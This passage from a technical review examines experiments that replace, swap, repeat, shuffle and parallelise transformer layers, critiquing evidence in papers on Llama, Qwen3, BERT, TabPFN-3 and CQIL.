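Zhao and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that BERT has a built-in tendency to share weights between layers. Part of their evidence comes from 12 models, each of which runs a single layer of their fine-tuned BERT-base 12 times. Without further training, their accuracy falls to chance. This agrees with the Llama 2 results, although the BERT test is harsher because it also replaces the first and last layers.

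Accuracy improves significantly only after three more epochs of fine-tuning. Models built from layers 2 to 5 do best, and those built from higher layers still do poorly.

Three epochs, or about 118,000 training examples, is tiny next to pretraining but normal for fine-tuning BERT on a classification task, so the repeated model had as much chance to learn the task as an ordinary BERT gets. A useful control would be to fine-tune a model with only one copy of the layer, or one with 12 random layers, for the same three epochs. If either did about as well, the recovery would be little evidence of how similar BERT's layers are. It also matters whether the 12 copies kept identical weights during fine-tuning, because otherwise training could have made them different again.

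Zhao and colleagues connect their result to ALBERT, a version of BERT whose layers share one set of weights from the start of training and which performs about as well. ALBERT shows that one set of weights can work at every depth if trained to, but not that any layer of an ordinary BERT can.

### Two distances between layers

Garcia replaces one layer at a time, which avoids the pile-up of errors. Let p be the intact model's next-token distribution, p(i←j) the distribution after a copy of layer j's weights goes into position i, and p(i↔j) the distribution after a swap. With E for the average over prompts, the two distances are

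d_replace(i, j) = max( E[KL(p ‖ p(i←j))], E[KL(p ‖ p(j←i))] )

d_swap(i, j) = E[KL(p ‖ p(i↔j))].

Measuring replacement in the worse of its two directions makes it look more harmful, but not by enough to explain the gap between replacing and swapping layers. For a typical pair of neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, the replacement distance in the worse direction is about 1.5 times that in the better one. For neighbours in the middle of that network, replacement distance averages 4.8 times swap distance.

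| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 31, all neighbours | 102, up to three positions apart |
| Smallest replacement distance | 0.005 nats (layers 11 and 12) | 0.171 nats (layers 15 and 17) |
| Pairs with replacement distance below 0.10 | 27 | 0 |
| Smallest swap distance | 0.001 nats (layers 25 and 26) | 0.056 nats (layers 25 and 26) |
| Pairs with swap distance below 0.10 | 31 | 18 |

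Swapping two layers can change a model's predictions much less than replacing one with the other. In Qwen3-8B, for example, swapping layers 25 and 26 changes the predictions by 0.056 nats, while replacing one with the other changes them by 0.334 nats.

The two distances roughly agree in GPT-2 but diverge in Pythia and Qwen3-8B, which at first suggested that rotary position encodings cause the gap. Garcia's small models trained from scratch don't support this explanation, since both kinds of encoding produced a similar pattern. Garcia also switched off the rotation in Qwen3-8B for 12 neighbouring pairs, and the gap persisted and widened in ten of them. This second test is weak because switching off the rotation alone changes the predictions by 2.50 nats, so the distances were measured on a badly damaged model.

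### Is the copy doing anything?

A small replacement distance may mean that the copied layer performs the function of the layer it replaced, or that the model barely needs that function. To tell which, we can remove the layer without replacing it and compare the results. Garcia's perplexity figures for GPT-2-Medium allow this comparison for the model's closest pair, layers 4 and 5, and for a combination that also involves layers 14 and 15.

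| Layers lost | Positions left empty | Positions filled with a copy of the preceding or following layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.6% | +5.5% (copy of 5) |
| 5 | +5.1% | +6.6% (copy of 4) |
| 5 and 15 | +11.8% | +14.9% (copies of 4 and 14) |

At best, the copy does only as well as skipping the layer. So the small distance between layers 4 and 5 mostly reflects how little GPT-2-Medium loses when either is missing, and isn't evidence that one can replace the other. Garcia describes such layers as computing approximately the same function, but these figures don't support that. By the 60-degree rule from earlier, a copy should do better than a skip when the two layers' updates point in similar enough directions, and here it doesn't.

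The same check is worth running on Llama-3.1-8B, where replacement distances are much smaller. Measuring KL divergence for the matching skips would show whether the distances are smaller because neighbouring layers can replace each other.

Garcia also tried putting the average of the two layers' weights into both positions. This changed the predictions by 1.85 nats, 51 times as much as replacing one layer with the other. Averaging can fail even when two layers compute the same thing, because they can store the same neurons in different orders, and averaging then mixes unrelated neurons. Averaging therefore tests whether the weights are aligned, and the result is little evidence about whether one layer can substitute for the other.

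### Choosing which layers to remove

Garcia's most striking result concerns pruning, the permanent removal of layers to make a model smaller and faster. If the two distances identify different layers as redundant, the choice of distance should affect how much pruning damages the model. The table shows the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2 after removing three layers.

| Basis for the choice | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
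|---|---|---|
| Swap distance | 15, 17, 20: +10.2% | 24, 25, 26: +40.3% |
| Replacement distance | 28, 31, 32: +48.1% | 9, 10, 11: +39.1% |
| Random | 10, 20, 25: +17.2% | 14, 19, 22: +40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by replacement distance does almost five times as much damage as removing those chosen by swap distance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the damage is about the same. The pattern holds for removing five layers, which does 45.4% damage with swap distance and 116.5% with replacement distance in Qwen3-8B, and about 85% with either in Llama-3.1-8B. Garcia recommends measuring both distances on any model before pruning it.

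That advice is harmless, but the evidence for it is shakier than the table suggests. The 10.2% comes from a version of the method that picks only from layers 15 to 21. Without this restriction, swap distance picks layers 17, 21 and 26, which cost 15.3%, only slightly less than the random set. In Llama-3.1-8B the random set does as well as either distance. These are single random sets, so they could be lucky ones, but they make it hard to credit the distances with much at this number of layers. (With five layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the random set does far worse, at 142.1%.)

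The layers removed from Qwen3-8B also don't match Garcia's stated rule, which scores each layer by its distance from its closest partner and removes the lowest-scoring layers first. By swap distance, layers 25 and 26 score lowest, but the method removes layer 17 first. By replacement distance, layers 15 and 17 score lowest, but the method removes layer 32 first. If it had started with layer 17 instead, both distances would have led to the same first removal, and the degradation would have been 2.5% instead of 11.2%. The first choices for Llama-3.1-8B do follow the rule. Maybe the Qwen3-8B choices came from an earlier set of measurements. Until someone explains the mismatch, the fivefold difference applies to two particular sets of layers and is only weak evidence about the two distances.

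In a separate check in the same paper, replacement distance even tracks the damage from removing a single layer more closely than swap distance does. Across pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation with that damage is 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for swaps. This isn't very surprising, since two layers can commute even when the model needs both. Garcia acknowledges that the link between swap distance and the damage from removal is empirical.

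*No Free Swap* is a single-author preprint, and one of its baselines also needs checking. In Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline using Block Influence, a score based on the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, led to the disastrous choice of layers 2, 3 and 5. But ShortGPT, the 2024 paper that introduced the score, reported removing deep layers from Llama 2, and Garcia's own summary of ShortGPT places the least influential layers in the middle.

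The two papers test different Llama models, but massive activations are another possible cause. If the code computes one cosine over all the tokens of a prompt, the huge and nearly constant values at the first token dominate it. The score then mostly reflects the absolute size of each update, which tends to be smaller in early layers. In Qwen3-8B, Block Influence selected layers 7, 8, 11, 15 and 17, all after layer 6, where the massive activations form. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. An easy check would be to compute the cosine separately for each token and leave out the first one.

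### How much a search can flatter itself

One can also search directly for layers that a frozen model can do without. Garcia did this for Qwen3-8B with a beam search, which builds sets one layer at a time and keeps the best three sets at each step. Garcia used swap distance to pick the starting candidates and measured perplexity to choose between sets.

Garcia ran the search twice, once using the same text to compare the sets and compute the final score, and once using WikiText-2's training portion for the search and its test portion for the final score.

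| Layers removed | Search and final score on the same text | Search on separate text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| 2 | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| 3 | +7.2% | +10.3% |
| 5 | +20.9% | +30.0% |

Choosing which three or five layers to remove by searching on the test text makes the damage look about 30% smaller than choosing them on separate text. Both texts come from the same collection of Wikipedia articles, so the difference might be larger with text from another source. The same problem affects searches for layers to repeat, where the test sets are often much smaller.

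### Running a block twice

Repeating layers 2 and 3 of a five-layer network as a block runs the layers in the order 1-2-3-2-3-4-5, so the second pass through the block starts from the output of the first. Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 7B two and three times to see whether the extra computation would help, but the model performed worse than the unmodified version.

By contrast, Ng (2026) reports in *LLM Neuroanatomy* that repeating layers produced a model, RYS-XLarge, that took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in mid-2024. The leaderboard ranked open-weight models on six benchmarks covering areas such as instruction following, hard maths and graduate-level science. Ng made the model by running a block of seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B twice, with no further training. In a forum post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*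 (2026), Ng says that scores rose on all the leaderboard's benchmarks, that repeating a single layer does nothing, and that repeating too many makes the model worse. Ng infers that pretraining produces circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

Others have since tried the method on different models. *CircuitProbe* (2026) finds that duplicating layers improves models with fewer than 3 billion parameters by 0.4% to 10.0% on benchmarks of 250 questions, and harms models with 7 billion or more. If these are percentage points, the smallest gain is one extra correct answer. The harm to larger models agrees with the Llama 2 7B result but not with Ng's result on a 72-billion-parameter model. *One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports a gain from repeating one layer of a small model, after trying 667 configurations. This conflicts with Ng's claim that repeating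 a single layer does nothing. The best block size may depend on the model.

A hobbyist's forum post, *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, reports the largest gain. The hobbyist repeated layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B and tested the modified model on 50 questions per task. Accuracy rose from 22% to 76% on logical deduction, from 48% to 64% on grade-school maths, and from 72% to 78% on a coding benchmark.

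With 50 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If someone tried all 111 blocks of three to five layers in a 40-layer model, and none truly helped, the best block would beat the average by about 18 points through luck, assuming independent errors. In practice, all the variants answer the same questions, so their errors partly cancel and luck would produce a smaller gain. But a 16-point gain in maths could largely be luck if the author chose the block using those same questions.

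The jump in logical deduction is too large for that explanation. However, 22% is about what guessing would score on this task, which is odd for a 24-billion-parameter model. The unmodified model may have been reasoning correctly but giving its answers in a form that the scorer rejected, in which case the extra pass could have fixed only the format. Reading a few of the original answers would probably show whether this happened.

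*CircuitProbe* avoids selecting on the benchmark by ranking candidate blocks with activation statistics from a small calibration set. The paper then modified and tested three models, and in each the top-ranked block was the best or close to it.

Three other papers make the gains seem more plausible, though each does something a little different:

- *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeats a range of layers in frozen models and uses interpolation to stabilize the hidden states. Across several benchmarks, it reports "modest but consistent" gains. If drift is what ruins repeated layers in Llama 2, blending the old and new states is a sensible remedy.
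- Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicate only the attention components. Repeating the initial ones once or twice often helps, with or without fine-tuning. So the useful place to repeat isn't always the middle, at least when the MLPs run only once.
- *From Growing to Looping* (2026) studies models that gain layers during training. Repeating middle blocks consistently improves them on reasoning tasks, but in the main version of this experiment the chosen block already loops during the last phase of training, so the model has a chance to adapt. Of the six four-layer blocks, the third and fourth work best.

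SOLAR 10.7B, a 2023 model from the Korean company Upstage, also contains duplicated layers. Its developers trained it further after the duplication, so its performance isn't evidence about frozen models.

### Is the second pass a second round of reasoning?

Ng and *CircuitProbe* both describe the repeated block as a reasoning circuit that gets to run twice. The gains don't establish this, because a second pass also has a much simpler effect. If f is the update of the whole block, two passes give

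x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)),

which to first order is x + 2f + Df·f. Skipping the block multiplies its update by 0, and repeating it multiplies the update by roughly 2. Only the last term depends on the second pass working from the results of the first.

Training could have made the block's update larger by scaling up the weights that write to the residual stream, so the average training loss should already be near its lowest at a multiplier of 1. Repeating a block should therefore usually make general text prediction worse. The best multiplier for a benchmark could be higher, because a benchmark measures something else. A model could therefore gain on some tasks while its perplexity rises, which is a good reason to report both benchmark scores and perplexity.

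The circuit explanation can be tested with little compute by running the block once, doubling its update and evaluating the model on the same benchmark. If the score rises as much as it does with two passes, a larger update in the same direction is enough to explain the gain. If only the two-pass version improves, the second pass is using what the first one computed, and the circuit explanation becomes more convincing.

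## Shuffling and reversing the middle layers

Unlike replacing or repeating layers, shuffling or reversing a span changes only the order in which the layers run. Language models still perform surprisingly well when their middle layers are reordered this way, though performance drops far more than when two neighbouring layers are swapped. A transformer that classifies tables performs badly after the same change.

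### From one swap to a whole span

A simple measure of disorder is the number of inversions, meaning pairs of layers that run in the opposite order from training. Swapping two neighbours creates one inversion. Reversing a span of n layers inverts all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a random order inverts half of them on average. The table gives the figures for a span of ten layers.

| Order of the ten layers | Inversions, out of 45 | Average distance a layer moves | Trained neighbours still side by side, out of 9 |
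|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swapped mid-span | 1 | 0.2 positions | 7 |
| Random (average) | 22.5 | 3.3 positions | 1.8 |
| Reversed | 45 | 5 positions | 9 |

Kendall's tau, which Veit and colleagues used for their image networks, rescales the same count as 1 − 2 × (inversions ÷ all pairs). Random orders average 0, but tau stayed well above that in their experiment. Their CIFAR-10 network has three stages of 18 blocks, and blocks never left their stage, so even completely shuffling every stage would leave tau at about 0.7. The smooth rise in error that they found therefore covers only fairly mild disorder.

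Reversing ten layers inverts 45 pairs. To first order, each inverted pair contributes a cross term of the same form as a single swap's, Dg·f − Df·g, and these errors add. If all 45 have the same length, the total error is √45, or about 6.7, times as long as one swap's when they are perpendicular, and 45 times as long when they all point the same way. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so the damage could be anywhere from 45 to about 2,000 times that of one swap. Garcia's mildest swap in Llama-3.1-8B did 0.001 nats of damage. Multiplying that by 45 gives 0.045 nats, which is still negligible, but multiplying it by 2,000 gives 2 nats, which would wreck the predictions.

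Real spans also contain pairs of layers that were never neighbours, and their cross terms may be larger or smaller. The approximation also gets worse as the layers' inputs become less like those in training. In a reversed span of ten layers, the input to the first layer to run lacks nine updates that it contained in training, while the input to the last includes nine that were not there in training.

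### Reordering Llama 2 and BERT-Large

Calvo González and colleagues shuffled every contiguous span of layers in Llama 2 7B, drawing a new random order for each forward pass. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1. (That is 11 layers counting both ends, though the paper says ten.) Shuffling early layers or the last two did much more damage.

They call the effect on perplexity surprisingly low, which is fair given that an average shuffle of 11 layers reverses the order of 27.5 pairs. But perplexity still rises by 47%, or 0.38 nats per token, slightly more than Garcia measured after skipping three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that many layers work at the same level of abstraction, contrary to the usual view that layers form a deep hierarchy. However, layers at different levels could also commute if each reads and writes information that the others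 don't use.

Sun and colleagues reversed the order of the layers in the same central spans of Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large that they had skipped. In a second experiment, they shuffled the layers in these spans and averaged the scores over ten random orders. Scores fell gradually as the span grew in both models and both experiments. They concluded that the order of the layers matters "somewhat".

Both kinds of reordering did better than skipping the same layers, so the layers still contribute something useful when they run out of order. The first-order picture suggests when this should hold. If ten updates are perpendicular and equally long, skipping them leaves an error √10 times the length of one update, while reversing them leaves an error √45 times the length of a typical pairwise error. Reversal therefore leaves a smaller error than skipping if the pairwise errors are less than about 0.47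 times as long as an update. For a random order, the threshold is 0.67. For a reversed span of 20 layers, it drops to 0.32 because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of layers. The advantage over skipping should therefore shrink as the span gets longer.

Random order also performed better than reversal. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because reversal is the exact opposite of the trained order, so any random order preserves at least as much of that order. This explanation fits the inversion count, but the averages don't show how much random orders differ from one another.

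Pythia-6.9B tolerates changes in layer order less well than Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, possibly because it runs attention and the MLP in parallel. In Llama 2, a layer's MLP can process the output of that layer's attention, whereas in Pythia only a later layer can, which may make the layers depend more on their order. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Pythia also differs from the other two models in its training data.

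### A hundred shuffles of BERT-base

The BERT experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a better idea of how much the particular order matters. They picked k of the 12 layers at random to stay in place, shuffled the rest and tested the model on MNLI without further training. For each k, they made 100 models this way. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they didn't exempt the first and last layers from shuffling.

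Accuracy fell steadily as fewer layers stayed in place, but the median reached chance only at three or fewer. With three in place, the average shuffle reverses the order of about 26 of the network's 66 pairs of layers. Even then, many individual models remained well above chance.

The number of inversions can't be the whole explanation. Swapping only BERT's first and last layers inverts 21 pairs, nearly as many, and leaves accuracy at 70%. That swap moves two layers a long way and leaves the other ten at their trained depth, whereas a shuffle with three fixed layers moves almost all the others. How many layers receive an unfamiliar input, or which ones, may matter more. The 100 models for each k would be enough to test this by comparing accuracy with the number of inversions, the distance moved and the new position of each layer.

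Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the shuffled models for three more epochs. With at least five layers fixed, some models matched or beat the original 80.14%, and models with fewer fixed layers still recovered much of the loss. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that most of BERT's layers are very similar.

The recovery is real, but the comparison with the baseline overstates it. The best of 100 models will look better than it is because the validation set is small. The baseline was also scored before the three extra epochs, so part of the improvement may come from more training on the task. Layers that do quite different things might recover just as quickly.

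Some of BERT-Large's tolerance is probably repair too, since Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it after reordering.

Zhao and colleagues ran similar shuffles on their small convolutional networks. The version with skip connections tolerated shuffling far better than the versions without them. But skip connections don't guarantee tolerance, as results from a different kind of transformer show.

### A transformer that needs its trained order

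TabPFN-3 is a transformer that classifies the rows of a table. Its input includes labelled example rows along with the rows to classify, so it needs no training on a new table. Its first two stages turn each row into a vector of 512 numbers, and a stack of 24 layers then compares the rows. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reordered these layers without changing their weights and measured average accuracy over 60 datasets.

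| Order of the 24 layers | Average accuracy | Datasets on which the trained order did better |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80.6% | |
| Shuffled | 65.0% | 58 of 60 |
| Reversed | 68.2% | 56 of 60 |

In the same paper, Gong and colleagues also stopped TabPFN-3 early, which is possible because its final part can make predictions from the output of any layer. Stopping after the first three layers lowered performance by 7.0 points (from 87.4% to 80.4%), while shuffling all 24 lowered it by 15.6. The two measurements cover different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that running the later layers in the wrong order can do more harm than leaving them out, the opposite of what happened in Llama 2.

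Part of the explanation may be that Gong and colleagues reordered the whole stack, including its first and last layers. In most of the tabular models that Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) tested in *Is One Layer Enough?*, skipping the first layer was especially harmful. *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) similarly found that swaps hurt most in the early layers. But Balef and colleagues found that two models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, relied less on their early layers, apparently because they encode the table more thoroughly beforehand. TabPFN-3 also does a lot of encoding before its 24 layers, so it may also rely less on its first layer. Shuffling only the middle 20 or so layers would show how much of the loss comes from moving the first and last ones, and would be a fairer comparison with Llama 2.

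More surprisingly, reversal did less harm than shuffling, even though it inverts all 276 pairs of layers and a random order inverts only 138 on average. Reversal does keep every layer next to its trained neighbours, so if neighbouring layers expect similar inputs, a reversed stack might avoid the abrupt jumps of a shuffled one. But this should also have helped reversal in Llama 2, where shuffling did less harm.

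Chance is a simpler explanation. Gong and colleagues describe the intervention as "a shuffled ordering", which may mean that they used a single random order. The BERT results show that accuracy varies a lot between orders, and averaging over 60 datasets wouldn't remove that variation if they all used the same order. The 3.2-point gap is therefore weak evidence that reversing the layers generally does less harm than shuffling them in this model. The evidence for a large drop from the trained order is much stronger.

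The results may rest on 30 datasets rather than the reported 60. The paper reports that the trained order beat the shuffled one on all 60 datasets in another measure, the compression of the row vectors near the end of the network, with a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁷. With the usual approximation for this test, 60 wins out of 60 would give about 10⁻¹¹, while 30 out of 30 would give almost exactly the published value. Thirty datasets would still be plenty to show that order matters to TabPFN-3.

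### Does reasoning depend more on layer order?

Under most of the interventions that Sun and colleagues tried on Llama 2 7B, scores fell fastest on ARC and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They fell more slowly on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, which tests whether the model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks do, perhaps because the model carries out some steps of reasoning in sequence within a single pass.

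This is plausible, since a layer that uses an intermediate result has to run after the layer that computes it. But the steep declines also occurred when Sun and colleagues skipped layers, which leaves the remaining layers in their trained order, so GSM8K and ARC may just be more fragile in general. To support the claim, one would need evidence that reordering hurts these tasks more than expected given how much skipping hurts them.

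There are at least two simpler reasons for GSM8K to be fragile. First, the model has to write out a whole solution, whereas on HellaSwag it only ranks a few given endings. If the altered model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of tokens, it gets through a 100-token solution without one only 37% of the time. Second, the final number has to be exactly right, whereas a multiple-choice answer changes only if the disturbance is large enough to push another option ahead. The wrong answer that Sun and colleagues print, from a model with parallel layers, has the correct set-up but incorrect arithmetic.

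The third reason is that even the intact Llama 2 7B does badly on GSM8K. Meta reported an accuracy of about 15% in 2023. On the rescaled score, where 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model, losing 5 percentage points from 15% lowers the score to 0.67, while losing 5 points from 75% on a four-choice task lowers it only to 0.90. The problems a model can barely solve are also likely to be the ones it gets wrong after a small disturbance. Gong and colleagues found a related pattern in TabPFN-3, where the later layers improved accuracy most on rows that were hard to tell apart from rows of another class. Their finding concerns depth rather than order, but it shows that difficulty alone can make inputs depend more on later computation.

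ARC is better evidence for the reasoning explanation, because it is multiple-choice and so doesn't involve long outputs or exact numbers. However, the benchmark Sun and colleagues used consists of science exam questions, many of which mainly require knowledge, although they call it abstract reasoning. WinoGrande arguably requires as much inference, yet it is one of the robust tasks. Low starting accuracy could also matter for ARC, at least on its harder questions.

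A good way to separate these explanations would be to add random noise to the residual stream of the intact model until its predictions on ordinary text differ from the original's as much as the shuffled model's do. If shuffling then lowered GSM8K scores more than noise did, while both lowered HellaSwag scores equally, layer order itself would have to matter for GSM8K, beyond the general damage to predictions. Giving both models a multiple-choice version of GSM8K would remove most of the effect of requiring long outputs and exact answers.

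### Training a model to choose its own order

All these models learned with their layers in one fixed order, so the experiments measure tolerance that training never asked for. Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, instead trained language models to choose the order themselves. (Researchers have also trained vision transformers with their layers in random order, which comes up later.)

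A LoL model has a few ordinary layers at the start and end. Between them, a small router repeatedly picks the next layer from a shared library, so a layer can run early, late, several times or not at all. The router makes one choice for each window of 128 tokens, using only information from earlier windows (or, for the first window, from the first token). The window boundaries shift from one step to the next so that information can pass between windows. Rahmani and colleagues also tried letting each token choose its own layer, which meant that tokens had to attend to vectors produced by different attention layers, but this made training unstable and performance poor.

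At about 1 billion parameters, a LoL model performed roughly as well as ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation. On ARC-Easy it scored 50.3%, against 49.5% for a fixed-order model with attention limited to nearby tokens. On HellaSwag all the models scored about 31%, too close to the 25% expected from guessing for a useful comparison. In a separate comparison with a mixture-of-experts model, LoL had a slightly higher loss, 2.80 against 2.75. So training can produce layers that work in many orders with little loss in performance, but this hasn't yet clearly improved ordinary language modelling.

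The models use this freedom. In one trained on ten languages, different languages took different routes through the same library, and languages written in the Latin script took similar routes. Rahmani and colleagues also trained models to solve mazes with five search algorithms that visit the cells in different orders. Only the router received the name of the algorithm. When they removed the name at test time and forced the model along the route typical of one algorithm, it followed that algorithm almost 100% of the time. Forcing the route also worked for five ways of solving sudoku.

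A route determines not only the order of the layers but also which layers run, how often each one runs and how strongly the model scales each layer's update. The rest of the network never received the algorithm's name, so during training the route was the only way to pass that information on. The experiment shows that a model can learn to tie a procedure to a route, but it doesn't show that layer order determines which procedure an ordinary transformer follows. Forcing routes that run the same layers the same number of times, with the same scaling but in different orders, would isolate the effect of order.

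Even these models keep some of the structure that limits frozen ones. Their first and last four layers have fixed positions, a choice Rahmani and colleagues adopted from earlier work on looped transformers. Each layer in the library also has a learned scale and bias for every depth, which in effect encode where in the sequence it is running. A shuffled Llama 2 layer gets no such adjustment. In the 1-billion-parameter model, most layers in the library still ran mainly at a few neighbouring depths, although the router could have used them anywhere.

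## Running middle layers in parallel

Parallel layers receive no updates from one another, unlike shuffled or reversed layers, which still receive updates from the layers that run before them. If a model still performs acceptably this way, several of its layers can run at once on separate processors. Two research groups have used this to make trained language models generate text faster.

### Summing and averaging

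For a span of M middle layers with input x and updates f₁ to f_M, summing the updates gives

x + f₁(x) + … + f_M(x),

and averaging the layers' outputs gives

x + (f₁(x) + … + f_M(x)) / M.

Both versions lose the cross terms. With ten layers, averaging also removes 90% of the combined update, so the result is close to skipping all ten.

Sun and colleagues average the outputs of the parallel layers. An early version of their diagram has the label "Sum", but they write that they send the layers' "averaged result" onwards, and the diagram in the 2025 AAAI version has the label "Avg". Their looping results, described below, also fit averaging better. Feeding a summed result back through the layers three times would add roughly three times the normal update, which should hurt the model, but looping helped in their experiments.

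### Results in Llama 2 and BERT-Large

Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large in parallel, widening the span step by step as in their skipping experiment. Scores fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Overall, running the layers in parallel did better than skipping them and worse than reversing their order.

They find it curious that reversing the layers worked better than averaging them, but the algebra suggests a simple reason. A reversed span still adds every update at roughly full size, and only the cross terms are wrong. Averaging also removes most of each update. If the updates are perpendicular and equally long, the error from averaging three layers is a third smaller than the error from skipping them, but with 15 layers it is only 7% smaller.

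One wrong answer illustrates what happens on GSM8K. The problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes, each with shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. The intact model multiplies each price by three, gets $49.50, $67.50 and $126, and adds them up to $243. With a handful of middle layers in parallel, the model sets up the same calculations but gets $50.50, $70.50 and $142. It then gives the total as $192.50, although those three numbers add up to $263.

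Sun and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may depend especially on layer order. That could be right, but one answer is weak evidence, and averaging makes it harder to interpret. The layers ran without each other's output, and each contributed only a fraction of its usual update. Either change could have caused the multiplication error. Running the same problems with summed updates would show whether the errors persist at full update size. It would also help to have a calculator fill in each result as the model writes its solution. If the score then recovered, arithmetic would be the main problem.

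### Looping the parallel layers

Sun and colleagues also fed the averaged output back into the same parallel layers. Three passes did clearly better than one, except when the span contained a single layer, because repeating one layer only adds extra copies of its update. Of all the variants they tested, three passes through parallel layers did the least damage in both models, followed by running the layers in random order.

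BERT-Large with looped layers sometimes beat the intact model, including when only an added output layer was trained. I wouldn't read much into this, because the average includes some very small language tasks, such as WNLI, which has 71 validation examples.

They also varied the number of passes from 1 to 28 in Llama 2 7B. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except for spans of 29 and 31 layers, which cover nearly the whole network.

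Sun and colleagues had predicted that looping would help because some layers may contribute only once they receive the right input. In their analogy, a painter who specialises in wheels adds them only after someone else has painted a car. When layers run in parallel, such a layer doesn't receive the other layers' updates until the second pass. This can also explain why longer spans need more passes. If layer 3 needs layer 2's output and layer 2 needs layer 1's, three passes are necessary, and a longer span can contain a longer chain of such dependencies.

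The earlier worked example with two layers suggests another explanation, which Sun and colleagues don't discuss: repeated passes may simply restore the update that averaging shrank. Write F for the sum of the M updates at x, and DF for its Jacobian. To second order, k averaged passes give

x + (k/M)·F + (k(k − 1)/(2M²))·DF·F.

The update is too small with fewer than M passes and too large with more, so the best number of passes should be about M. This predicts that the best number grows in proportion to M, even if no layer depends on another's output.

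The last term makes the explanations hard to tell apart. DF·F contains the cross terms of every pair of layers, in both orders. After M passes, each has a weight of (1 − 1/M)/2, which is a quarter for two layers and close to a half for many. So looping restores the size of the update and also part of the effect that earlier layers normally have on later ones. Each cross term also appears in half of all random layer orders, which may be why looping and shuffling gave such similar results.

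But restoring the update's size can't easily explain the whole result. Over a span of 15 layers, three passes restore only about a fifth of the summed update, while running the layers in random order keeps roughly all of it. If looping still does better at that length, the later passes must add more than their first-order share. Sun and colleagues plot the comparison as curves, so the size of the advantage at each length is unclear.

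Dividing the summed update by the number of passes, k, instead of by M would separate the two explanations. The total update would stay about the same size for any k, but more passes would give the layers more chances to respond to each other. If the score barely changed with k, restored size would be enough to explain the benefit of looping. If it kept rising, that would mean the layers need each other's output.

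### Full-size updates and shorter groups

Calvo González and colleagues ran layers in parallel in a single pass and summed their updates. In Llama 2 7B, doing this with layers 17 to 27 raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.3, about the same as the 9.1 they got from shuffling layers 15 to 25. So the model remains usable after one pass when the updates keep their full size. They didn't try averaging the updates on the same span, so this doesn't show how much of the damage in Sun and colleagues' experiment came from shrinking the updates.

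The similarity to shuffling is roughly what the first-order picture predicts. Running layers in parallel loses one cross term from each pair of layers. A random order keeps half the pairs in their original order, on average, and for each reversed pair it replaces the correct cross term with an incorrect one. If all these terms are perpendicular and equally long, the total errors from the two changes have the same typical length.

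Running layers in parallel pairs saves more time than running one long span in parallel, for about the same rise in perplexity. Calvo González and colleagues also split layers 4 to 29 into 13 consecutive pairs, ran the two layers in each pair in parallel, and passed their summed result to the next pair. Perplexity rose to 9.1, about the same as with the single ten-layer span, but the number of sequential steps fell from 32 to 19, rather than to 23. Running ten layers at once cuts all 45 connections between them, while the 13 pairs cut only 13. Groups of three did less well than pairs.

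### CQIL

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already turned parallel layers into a practical method in *CQIL* ("concurrent computation of quasi-independent layers"). They worked mainly with Meta's original LLaMA models and started from the observation that neighbouring layers receive very similar inputs, especially deep in the network and in larger models.

A layer might respond strongly to a small difference in its input, so similar inputs don't guarantee similar outputs. To check, researchers gave one layer of LLaMA-7B at a time the input of an earlier layer, while still adding its update in the usual place. Giving most middle layers their predecessor's input had little effect on perplexity, but layers near both ends were sensitive to the change. This experiment tests a layer's dependence on its predecessor more directly than a swap does, because it initially changes only one layer's input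 and doesn't move any updates.

CQIL leaves the early layers and usually the last two unchanged and divides the rest into groups of two or four consecutive layers. Within a group, each layer runs its attention on the shared input and then its MLP, and the model sums all the updates. In a partial repair called bypassing, once the layers of a group have finished their attention step, each one passes its attention output to the next layer's MLP, as would happen in the trained order. This restores one part of the cross term but requires some communication between GPUs.

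Bypassing has a modest effect. In LLaMA-7B with groups of four, the average score is 60.9 without bypassing, 61.2 when attention outputs go one layer ahead, and 61.5 when they go three layers ahead. Latency, the time the model takes to respond, hardly changes. The main results use a bypass of one layer.

| Model | Layers in groups | Sequential steps | Average score | MMLU | Latency reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
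| LLaMA-7B | None | 32 | 65.0 | 35.1 | |
| | 13–30, pairs | 23 | 63.2 | 32.9 | 27.0% |
| | 15–30, fours | 20 | 61.5 | 33.2 | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 40 | 67.8 | 46.7 | |
| | 11–38, pairs | 26 | 65.0 | 40.7 | 34.0% |
| | 15–38, fours | 22 | 65.4 | 43.1 | 43.2% |
| LLaMA-33B | None | 60 | 71.7 | 58.2 | |
| | 11–58, pairs | 36 | 69.2 | 50.5 | 38.6% |
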